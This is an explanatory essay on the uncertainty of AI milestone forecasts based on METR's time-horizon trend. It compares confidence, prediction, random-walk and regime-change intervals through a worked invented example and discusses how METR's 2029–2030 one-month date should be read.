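# Confidence intervals on AI trends and the uncertainty of milestone dates

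## What an error bar on a forecast date can cover

Forecasters often estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability by trend extrapolation. They fit a line to past test results and extend it until it meets a chosen threshold. The date on which it does is the *milestone date*. Forecasters usually give a range around this date, with a percentage attached, and draw it as an error bar or a shaded band. The width of the range depends on which uncertainties the calculation includes. Many calculations include little more than uncertainty about where the line through past results runs, and leave out the ways in which future results may depart from that line.

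The best-known AI trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.

### From test scores to a date

METR scores each AI model by its *time horizon*, which is how long people take to complete the tasks that the model finishes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes people three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes them eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

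To measure how long each task takes a human, METR timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. Where there was no usable attempt, a researcher estimated the time. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Success rates fall as human time rises, so METR fitted a smooth falling curve for each model and found the human time at which the curve passes 50%. That time was two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

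A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours; the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% is the success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

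METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same amount. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on this scale, and the line's slope gives the *doubling time*. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

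The last input to the forecast is the threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, roughly the number of hours a person works in a month. They reasoned that new employees start to be worth their pay after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up the background knowledge a job requires. They also drew on Richard Ngo's argument that an AI better than most experts at month-long tasks could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or about three years and eight months at 207 days each. Kwa and colleagues worked from the fitted line rather than from o3 alone, and published a central estimate of mid-2029 with an 80% interval about two years wide.

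Models have since moved much closer to that threshold. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the best models at about one human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, about two doublings remain.

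### Where the doubt comes from

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the slope and level of the fitted line, assuming the line has the right shape. METR used a limited number of tasks and models, and another equally reasonable set of tasks would have produced a slightly different line. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The one-month threshold is six and a half doublings beyond o3, which would take about three years at 166 days per doubling and about four years and three months at 240.

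The slope is still the best-measured quantity on the chart. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and shifts the trend line up without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, reanalysed the trend without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

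*Scatter* is how far individual models fall above or below the trend line. It would remain even if a forecaster knew the line perfectly, because companies release models of uneven strength at uneven intervals. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such jump. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At the 2019–2025 rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have risen only to about six and a half hours in that time. A model at twice the line's value reaches a threshold one doubling time before the line does, so at that rate a surprise of this size brings a milestone forward by almost seven months.

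Some of the scatter on the chart comes from measurement error. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been close to the old trend or far above it. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein insisting that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The error bar on a single model's dot covers this measurement error but doesn't directly show when a later model will cross a threshold.

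*Regime change* is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate or *functional form* (its assumed shape, such as exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, or doubling times of roughly 7.5 and 3.5 months. A milestone two doublings away would take about 15 months to reach at the earlier rate and about 7 months at the later one.

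The rate could change again, in either direction. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents and, eventually, automating AI research would be more likely to speed the trend up, and that limits on computing power could slow it down. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

A regime change is hard to tell from scatter while it is happening, because both first appear as one or two models above or below the trend line. For example, o3 sat well above the 2019–2025 trend, and Kwa and colleagues took this as a possible sign that growth had sped up. The distinction matters for a milestone date because one unusually strong model brings the date forward by a fixed amount, whereas a new growth rate shifts it by more the more distant the threshold is.

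A forecaster could get the slope, the scatter and every bend right and still mislead people if the time horizon does not track the capability that matters to them. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. If both horizons double every seven months, that gap is a lag of three to four years, but if they grow at different rates, the lag changes over time and adding a fixed number of years to the software forecast will not correct for it.

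Tasks with no checkable answer raise the same worry. Faisal reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the results good enough. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities, on work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

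Even within software, equal distances on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

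*Total forecast uncertainty* combines doubt about the trend line, scatter around it, the chance that its slope changes, and doubt about whether people interpret the number correctly.

### What "95%" promises

The percentage on an interval has a different meaning for each of three kinds of interval.

A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the slope of the trend. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produced the range, because any single range either contains the true value or does not. If METR built its task suite afresh a thousand times by the same methods, tested the same models each time, and calculated an interval each time, about 950 of those intervals would contain the true slope, provided that the statistical model is right.

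Building a thousand task suites would be too expensive, so METR approximates this with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling existing data. A computer randomly draws groups of related tasks from the existing suite, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. The same group can be drawn more than once. The computer then refits everything to the resampled data and records the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the recorded values as the interval. To get an interval for a milestone date, the computer also extends each refitted line to the threshold and records the date when it crosses.

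A bootstrap captures only the kinds of variation it resamples. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, and its intervals include that. The intervals leave out errors in the human completion times, which the note says could be considerable, since about one in five of the researchers' estimates is off by more than a factor of four. They also leave out the choice of curve that links success to task length. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

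A *prediction interval* is a range for something not yet observed, such as the horizon of a model due next spring. If the assumptions hold, 95% prediction intervals contain the future result 95% of the time. A prediction interval is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date because it includes scatter around the line as well as uncertainty about the line itself. More data also affects the two intervals differently. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of its interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. More tasks and more models will keep narrowing the uncertainty about past models and the line through them. They can also remove the scatter that comes from poor measurement, but new models will still land above or below the line because companies release models of uneven strength.

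A *credible interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with stated prior probabilities and updates them on the data. Given the data, the model and the prior, the quantity has a 95% probability of lying within a 95% credible interval, which is what most readers take a 95% interval to mean. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on a forum, gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The post's author warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as known. A credible interval can describe either the line or a future model, so a reader can't tell from the word "credible" alone whether the interval includes scatter around the line.

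The range of 3.7 to 5.1 months also holds only if growth is exponential. This makes it a *conditional interval*, one that is valid only if stated assumptions hold. It is conditional on the functional form, meaning that the calculation assumed the shape of the trend and measured uncertainty only within that shape. All 10,000 refitted lines in METR's bootstrap are straight. Their slopes vary, but none can bend in 2027 because the procedure fits only straight lines. METR's measurements page reports that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than either linear growth or a particular faster-than-exponential curve. METR rejects a curve that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would drastically change the predicted ceiling. These reasons support fitting a straight line to past data, but the width of a conditional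 interval does not indicate how long the line will stay straight.

Suppose a chart shows a trend line crossing the one-month threshold in 2029, with a 95% range from 2028 to 2030. If the range came from refitting straight lines, it describes where the line through past results would cross if the trend continued. Many people will read it as a 95% chance that an AI able to do a month's work arrives between 2028 and 2030. But the threshold is crossed when a company releases a model that scores above it. That may be an unusually strong model well ahead of the line, and the trend may have a different slope by then. Even a model that scores above the threshold may not be able to do a month of anyone's actual job. As results accumulate, the range for the line will usually shrink, which can make the date look more certain even though the chance that the trend will bend has not changed.

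## One trend, four intervals: a worked calculation

An invented example shows how much each kind of uncertainty widens the interval around a milestone date. Suppose ten AI models come out four months apart over three years, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithm of their time horizons, so that each vertical unit is one doubling.

The line rises by two doublings a year (a doubling time of six months) and reaches two hours when the tenth model comes out. The models scatter around the line with a *residual standard deviation*, s, of 0.5 doublings, which means that a model's typical vertical distance from the line is a factor of about 1.4.

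Going from two hours to 167 hours takes 6.4 doublings, because 2 × 2^6.4 is about 167. At two doublings a year, the line reaches the threshold 3.2 years after the last model.

### Doubt about the line

If the trend really is straight and the models scatter around it independently, the standard error of the line's height at a date t is

s × √( 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Sxx )

Here n is the number of models and t̄ is their average release date. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and t̄, so it is larger when the record is longer. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's level, and the other term reflects uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope moves the line further at dates further from t̄.

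In the example, Sxx is 9.17. The average release date is 1.5 years before the last model, so the crossing is 4.69 years from the pivot. The level term is 0.1 and the slope term is 4.69²/9.17, or 2.40. The standard error is therefore 0.5 × √2.50, or 0.79 doublings, and nearly all of it comes from the slope.

A 95% interval extends 2.306 standard errors to each side, a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating s from only a few models. This gives ±1.8 doublings. Dividing by the slope of two doublings a year gives about ±0.9 years.

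Dividing by the slope is a shortcut that makes the interval look symmetric when it isn't. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 doublings a year, and a shallow slope delays the milestone by more than an equally plausible steep slope brings it forward. The edges of the band reach 167 hours at 2.4 and 4.3 years after the last model, whereas the shortcut gives 2.3 and 4.1 years.

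This calculation is almost a century old. Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling published confidence bands for fitted lines in 1929, in *Applications of the Theory of Error to the Interpretation of Trends*. Arrow and Lehmann point out in *Harold Hotelling* that this was several years before Jerzy Neyman developed the general theory of confidence sets. METR's bootstrap is another way to calculate the same kind of range.

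### Scatter that doesn't last

A new model will not sit exactly on the line. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a regression course, illustrates the point with skin cancer deaths at different latitudes. Suppose the average rate at 40 degrees north were known to be 150 deaths per 10 million people, with a standard deviation of 20. The rate in any one place at that latitude could still easily be anywhere from 110 to 190. When the average also has to be estimated, the two variances add, and the standard error for a new observation becomes

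s × √( 1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Sxx )

This formula differs from the one for the line only by the 1 under the root. In the example, that raises the standard error from 0.79 to 0.94 doublings and widens the 95% interval from ±0.9 to about ±1.1 years.

At the crossing, the prediction interval is only 18% wider than the confidence interval, because the slope term has grown to 2.40 while the scatter term is still 1. *Estimation and Prediction*, a chapter of an open statistics textbook, says that this extra 1 usually makes the interval much wider, and within the range of the data it does. At the average release date of the ten models, the prediction interval is 3.3 times as wide as the confidence interval, and at the last model it is still about twice as wide.

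Both textbooks give their formulas for dates within the range of the data, but the example's crossing falls 3.2 years after the end of a three-year record.

### Shocks that last

Using 1 under the root also means assuming that each model's distance from the line is independent of the last one's, so that after an unusually strong model, later models are still expected to follow the same trend. This is reasonable if the strong result was a lucky measurement, but less so if the developer had found a better way to train, since later models will probably be trained that way too.

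A *random walk with drift* is the simplest model in which surprises last. Each new result equals the previous result, plus an average step (the drift), plus a random shock. The next result starts from wherever the last one landed, so the shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use this model for the falling costs of technologies, and test it on 53 of them. The variance of a forecast τ steps ahead is

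K² × ( τ + τ²/m )

where K is the standard deviation of the shock at each step and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from future shocks piling up, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats at every step and so grows with the square of the distance.

Set K at 0.5 doublings and treat each four-month release as a step. The crossing is then 9.6 steps away, and ten models have nine steps between them. The two terms are 9.6 and 10.2, almost equal, and the standard error is 0.5 × √19.8, or 2.2 doublings. The multiplier is again 2.306, since Farmer and Lafond's errors follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval is ±5.1 doublings, or about ±2.6 years. (A random-walk forecast starts from the latest result, so this assumes that the tenth model sits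 on the line.)

Even if the drift were known perfectly, the interval would be about ±1.5 years, which is wider than the whole textbook prediction interval. It grows again if shocks also tend to be followed by others in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond's extended formula for this case gives about ±3.3 years when half of each shock is repeated at the next step and K is unchanged.

The shortcut of dividing by the slope causes a larger error here. It gives a range of 0.6 to 5.8 years, but the edges of the random-walk band reach 167 hours at 1.6 and 9.4 years. The upper end is so late because nine noisy steps are also compatible with much slower average growth, of less than one doubling a year.

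Setting K equal to s is a fair comparison because the two values describe similar charts. A random walk with shocks of 0.5 doublings typically leaves residuals of about 0.45 around a line fitted to ten of its points. The difference is in the order of the residuals. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of teaching notes from SMU, plots 100 simulated points of each kind. The random walk wanders slowly from one side of its trend to the other, while the independent points cross theirs constantly. This difference is hard to see with only ten points.

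A forecaster who picks the wrong model gets an interval that is too narrow or too wide. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) shows that when a straight line is fitted to random-walk data, the usual formula understates the standard error of the slope by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of observations. In the paper's simulations with 100 observations, the true spread of the estimated slopes was 12 times the formula's standard error. In the ten-model example, it would be about three times. Fitting a random walk to points that scatter independently around a line overstates the standard error of the growth rate by a similar factor.

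The ±2.6-year interval is correct if surprises are permanent, but real AI results probably mix lasting improvements with measurement noise and one-off failures, which would put the right width between ±1.1 and ±2.6 years. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, recommends a random-walk trend as the safer choice for long horizons, because using a fixed line means assuming that its slope will never change.

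### A change of pace

Even the random walk has a constant average growth rate. To include a regime change, the forecaster has to specify the possible changes and how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the doubling time stays at six months, a 20% chance that it falls to four months, and a 20% chance that it rises to 12 months, with any change starting immediately after the last model. These probabilities are invented, like everything else in the example, and can't be derived from the ten data points.

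The central crossing dates are 3.2 years with no change, 2.1 years with faster growth and 6.4 years with slower growth. Dividing the prediction interval's 0.94 doublings of uncertainty by each scenario's slope gives standard deviations of 0.47, 0.31 and 0.94 years. Treating each scenario's date as normally distributed and weighting the three distributions by the scenarios' probabilities gives a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 7.5 years. The median is still 3.2 years, so a forecast that gave only a central date would not change.

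About 86% of the variance in this mixture comes from differences between scenarios. The statistician David Draper found a comparable share in real forecasts, as Chatfield describes in *Prediction Intervals* (1998). Draper took ten econometric models proposed for predicting oil prices from data up to 1980, and none of their intervals for 1990 contained the actual price. Uncertainty within the selected model accounted for only about 20% of the total variance, but Chatfield notes that analysts normally count only that part.

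The exact probabilities affect the late end of the range less than the assumed speed of the slow scenario does. Cutting the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 5%, and adding the difference to "no change", lowers the late end only from 7.5 to 6.4 years. Leaving the slowdown out would lower it to about four years. A forecaster who thought growth might stall completely could give a 95% interval a finite upper limit only by putting the chance of a stall below 2.5%.

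A single range also hides the shape of this forecast. The crossing has less than a 2% chance of falling between 4.3 and 5 years, although that period is well inside the interval. Chatfield suggests that when a forecast has separate peaks, it may be sensible to give two or more separate intervals.

A forecaster could instead estimate the bend from the data by fitting a curve with one extra term (a quadratic), but ten models provide very little information about curvature. If s stayed at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval at the crossing would widen from ±1.8 doublings to about ±10, too wide to date a milestone usefully. *The Perils of Polynomials* called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate such trends decades ago. The forecaster therefore has to either assume a shape or judge how likely the alternatives are.

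In METR's original forecast, a different growth rate gave a date outside the interval. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% range that began in mid-2028, but added that the date could be as soon as early 2027 if the faster growth of 2024–2025 continued.

### How the four compare

| Calculation | Standard error at the crossing | 95% interval by the shortcut | 95% range, years after the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
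| Confidence interval for the line | 0.79 doublings | ±0.9 years | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Prediction interval, independent scatter | 0.94 doublings | ±1.1 years | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Random walk with drift | 2.2 doublings | ±2.6 years | 1.6 to 9.4 |
| Regime change, with independent scatter | differs by scenario | not symmetric | 1.8 to 7.5 |

The ranges in the last column come from the edges of each band, except for the regime-change row, which uses the normal approximation.

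Published milestone dates are often criticized for giving a confidence interval where a prediction interval was needed. The criticism is statistically correct, but switching intervals would barely change the forecast. Replacing the first row with the second adds two months to each side. Replacing it with the third adds about 20 months by the same shortcut, so independent scatter accounts for only about a tenth of the extra width. Most of it comes from lasting surprises and changes in the growth rate, which standard regression packages leave out of their prediction intervals.

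Independent scatter accounts for more of the uncertainty when the threshold is close. With only two doublings left, the line in the example would cross after one year. The confidence interval would be ±0.5 years, the prediction interval ±0.8 and the random-walk interval ±1.2, so independent scatter would account for about two-fifths of the difference between the first and the last. The regime-change scenarios would also be closer together, with crossings at eight months, one year and two years. METR's best models are now about two doublings from the one-month threshold, so ordinary scatter is a larger part of the uncertainty about that date than it was in 2025.

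### The first model over the threshold

All four calculations estimate when the trend, or a typical model near it, reaches 167 hours, but the milestone is passed when the first model reaches that length. The gap between the two dates depends on how widely models scatter around the trend and how often new ones come out.

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) studies the mathematics of this situation, in which independent random values added to a steady drift set new records. One application is record-breaking temperatures in a slowly warming climate, where the drift is small compared with the scatter and a record can reach a given level well before the average does.

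The effect is weak in the invented example. If the forecaster knows the line exactly and models keep coming every four months with independent scatter of 0.5 doublings, there is about a 24% chance that a model passes the 167-hour mark before the line does. On average, the first model passes it at 3.3 years, slightly after the line, because the line can cross between releases, before the next model is out.

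More frequent releases reverse this. With a new model every month, the chance of an early crossing is about 79%, and the first crossing comes six weeks before the line's on average. If the scatter is also twice as large, at one full doubling, the average lead grows to more than five months. A forecaster who reports the line's crossing as the arrival date will therefore tend to predict too late a date in a field where many developers release models often.

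Some of those early crossings would be false. If the scatter is partly measurement error, the first model to score above 167 hours likely scored higher than its true horizon, which may still be below the threshold.

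## The case for publishing an interval that assumes the trend holds

In the ten-model example, the forecaster would have to make up the odds of a change in the growth rate to account for one. The forecaster can instead publish an interval for the milestone date that assumes the trend continues, state that assumption, and let readers judge how likely it is to hold. METR's time-horizon paper is the best-known AI forecast of this kind. METR published it in March 2025 and later revised it to add newer models, including o3.

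### From task results to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues first count each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a score on a continuous scale, they set a pass mark that represents human performance. For each AI model they then fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. That happens when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building crosswords of different sizes. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, which keeps a large family from dominating the result.

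The formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time humans take to do them. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and predicted held-out results better than the standard method.

An ordinary regression then fits log h against release date, with one point for each of 12 frontier models. Its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, and the bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

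The bootstrap redraws tasks and attempts but keeps the same AI models and the same straight-line form. The interval therefore mainly measures how much the slope depends on which tasks METR happened to have, and it narrows as tasks are added. The textbook formula in the ten-model example also gives a confidence interval for a slope, but its only source of uncertainty is the scatter of models around the line, so that interval narrows as models are added.

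The choice of tasks can change a single model's horizon a great deal. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite, lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This is largely because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about optimizing machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

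The slope is much steadier, partly because the horizons in the 2025 paper span nearly 12 doublings. If the horizon at one end of that range were wrong by a factor of two, the slope would change by less than a tenth.

### The one-month date

To forecast when AI will reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon, Kwa and colleagues changed their data at random in several ways. For each kind of change, they made 10,000 draws, refitted the line each time, and recorded when it reached that horizon. Each row of their chart shows the results for one kind of change, with a box covering the middle half of the dates and lines extending to the 10th and 90th percentiles to show the middle 80%.

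| Row of the chart | What changes from draw to draw |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | Which of a model's attempts at each task count |
| Models | Which AI models the line is fitted to |
| Weighting and regularization | The settings used to fit the success curves, in ten combinations |
| Baseline noise | The human time for every task, multiplied by a random factor that reflects how much people's times vary |

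The row for models partly fills a gap in the headline bootstrap by measuring how much the line depends on which AI models METR tested. It still doesn't include the scatter of future models around the line.

Kwa and colleagues explain that their 80% interval around mid-2029 is only about two years wide because they assign little probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months. They also fitted a line to only the 2024 and 2025 models, which put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in this line because it used only seven frontier models.

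The revised paper contains two versions of the main range. In the introduction, the trend reaches one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with no percentage attached. In the discussion, the range is an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The shorter range is probably the intended one, because it matches the stated width of two years. The two versions differ by a year at the late end, which is half the width of the shorter range.

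In the chart's caption, Kwa and colleagues warn that the rows leave out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work. They write that these are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". In the main text, they add that real forecasts will have larger errors than a simple extrapolation. The two-year interval was therefore meant to describe only part of the METR researchers' uncertainty about the date.

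### Why the authors stopped there

Calculating a wider interval requires information about how the trend might bend, and 12 models provide very little. An exponential curve with only two parameters explained at least 96% of the variation in the logged horizons. Kwa and colleagues thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to fit the noise than to improve the forecast.

METR considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. When that extra growth is small, the curve is almost identical to an ordinary exponential over the period of the data and diverges only later. A curve that levels off is also hard to tell from an exponential early on, which is one reason METR rejected it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis with data from more models, reached the conclusion in its title.

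The straight line is the simplest of several shapes that fit the data. Although the data can't show whether the trend will last, they do show how fast horizons grew between 2019 and 2025, and when horizons would reach one month at that rate.

In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that the trend should be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less time than the one before. He reasoned that an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would hardly need several more doublings to manage 160-year tasks. One of the paper's authors largely agreed, but replied that such a forecast would be too speculative for an academic paper. It would depend heavily on prior beliefs, since nobody knew whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% shorter.

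The assumed speed-up in doublings affects the milestone date considerably. Suppose the first doubling after o3 takes 207 days. The horizon reaches 167 hours, or one month of work, after about 3.7 years if every doubling takes equally long, 2.8 years if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 2.2 years if each is 20% shorter. The gap widens for longer horizons, and the horizon becomes infinite after 5.7 years under the 10% assumption and after 2.8 years under the 20% assumption. The 12 data points give almost no help in choosing between these assumptions, so an interval that covered them all would mostly reflect the forecaster's opinion about the speed-up.

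Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, gave a more extreme example in a January 2026 note for METR. The AI Futures Model, a separate forecasting model, has a setting for how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder. Changing that one setting can move the model's forecast for an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### How well the data support the slope

An interval that describes only the past trend and its continuation requires a well-established trend. Before METR's researchers had a six-year record, they studied nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that horizons doubled about every six months, with very wide error bars. When they used only the 2024 models, the estimated doubling time was about three months. They decided that no extrapolation from so short a record would be robust.

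They responded by writing 66 very short tasks, which let them extend the trend back to 2019. Even GPT-2 and GPT-3 had some chance of passing most of these tasks. A line fitted only to models from 2023 onward, without the new short tasks, has a doubling time of 172 days. When extended backward, it matches the longer trend within the margin of error. Few AI trends have passed this kind of check, although it used only models that already existed.

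Other evidence supports the slope. When Kwa and colleagues required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was 204 days, or about seven months. Success rates rose at similar speeds on tidy tasks and on messier ones, which have unclear feedback or other complications of real work. A July 2025 study of nine benchmarks, in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, found rates of improvement generally similar to the seven-month doubling, according to METR's *Research* page.

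Errors in the level of the line, as opposed to its slope, have a modest effect on the date. If every horizon were ten times too high, the milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years, later. Real errors have been much smaller. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the whole line by 20% would delay the milestone by about two months. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring the date forward by two and a half to four months.

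Kwa relied on the same reasoning when he defended the paper. He conceded that estimates for single models were imprecise, and wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. He thought the paper had done well on the important results, which were the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and the date when a straight extension of it reaches a horizon of one month, which he gave as 2030. He argued that because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even errors in human times that grew with task length would barely affect the doubling time.

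He did pass on one objection from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who had pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The human times would then understate the difficulty of those tasks, and the doubling time itself could be wrong. The public data can't settle whether this happened. Both objections concern the upper end of the line, the part nearest the milestone.

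### Leaving the rest to readers

A conditional interval helps readers who disagree with the forecaster. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that growth will speed up can use METR's range for the other 70% and add a faster scenario of their own. If METR had published a single wide range that included its own odds of a change in the trend, that reader could not have removed them.

Cotra used the trend in this way in January 2026, when she forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her central guess to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and the same chance of more than about 40. By early March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She had adjusted in the right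 direction but not by enough, even though she knows the subject far better than most people who see METR's chart.

METR's researchers have also published their broader views separately from the trend. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (METR, 2025) lists a paper, co-written by a METR staff member, on how slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of time horizons. *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) lists another researcher's model of when AI will do nearly all AI research. Keeping this work separate lets a reader reject the assumptions about computing power or automation and still accept the measured slope. But someone who reads only the trend paper sees a date with a two-year range and no estimate of how much wider its authors' own range would be.

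### What happens when the condition is doubtful

Stating a condition helps only the readers who see it. Kwa and colleagues stated theirs more than once. The sentence with the 2028–2030 range begins with the assumptions that the trend continues and that the results carry over to real-world tasks. The rest of the sentence gives an "80% confidence interval for the release date" of AI that can complete month-long software tasks. Anyone who repeats only that second half is giving a probability for a future event, which METR didn't calculate. METR's interval is for when a fitted line crosses 167 hours.

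The wording of the milestone also affects which event is being forecast. If one success is enough, an AI may count as one that "can complete" month-long software tasks well before it reaches a 50% horizon of one month. METR's research page lists early results from April 2026 in which AI agents finished coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

Better wording would fix both problems, but the condition itself would still be unlikely to hold. Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, before the one-month (167-hour) milestone, and that this would shorten the remaining wait. So they expected the trend to steepen on the way there, although they also thought that limits on computing power might slow it somewhat. The interval therefore assumes steady growth all the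 way to one month, which they had reason to think would not happen.

They had early evidence of a change too. If the long-run trend had still held, a model as far above it as o3 would have been very unlikely (p = 0.006). In January 2026, Kwa reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. That implies a doubling every three and a half months, whereas a doubling time of 207 days would give growth of about two and a half times over the same period. Some of the difference may be measurement error, for the reason Cunningham gave, but METR's later measurements have also been above the old trend.

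Kwa's defence of the 2030 date is compatible with all of this, because the date follows correctly from extending the long-run slope, whatever happens next. That makes the forecast hard to test. If a model reaches a one-month horizon in 2027, a critic can call the forecast wrong, but a defender can answer that it no longer applied because the trend didn't continue. That answer isn't available for an unconditional interval, which has to allow for changes in the trend.

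The longer record makes this problem worse. Adding models from 2019 to 2022 let METR estimate the slope more precisely, but the forecast then depends on one growth rate lasting from 2019 until about 2029. If growth changed in 2024, the older models narrow the interval while moving it away from the right date. The 2024–2025 line avoids the old data but has wide error bars. The author who replied to the forum commenter said the two dates, 2027 from the recent models and 2029–2030 from the full record, already roughly bracketed the team's uncertainty. The paper gives both dates, but its 80% interval surrounds only the later one.

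The bootstrap also mainly measures errors that matter less than the ones it leaves out. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add 0.6 years, whereas if future doublings took twice as long, that would add 4.8.

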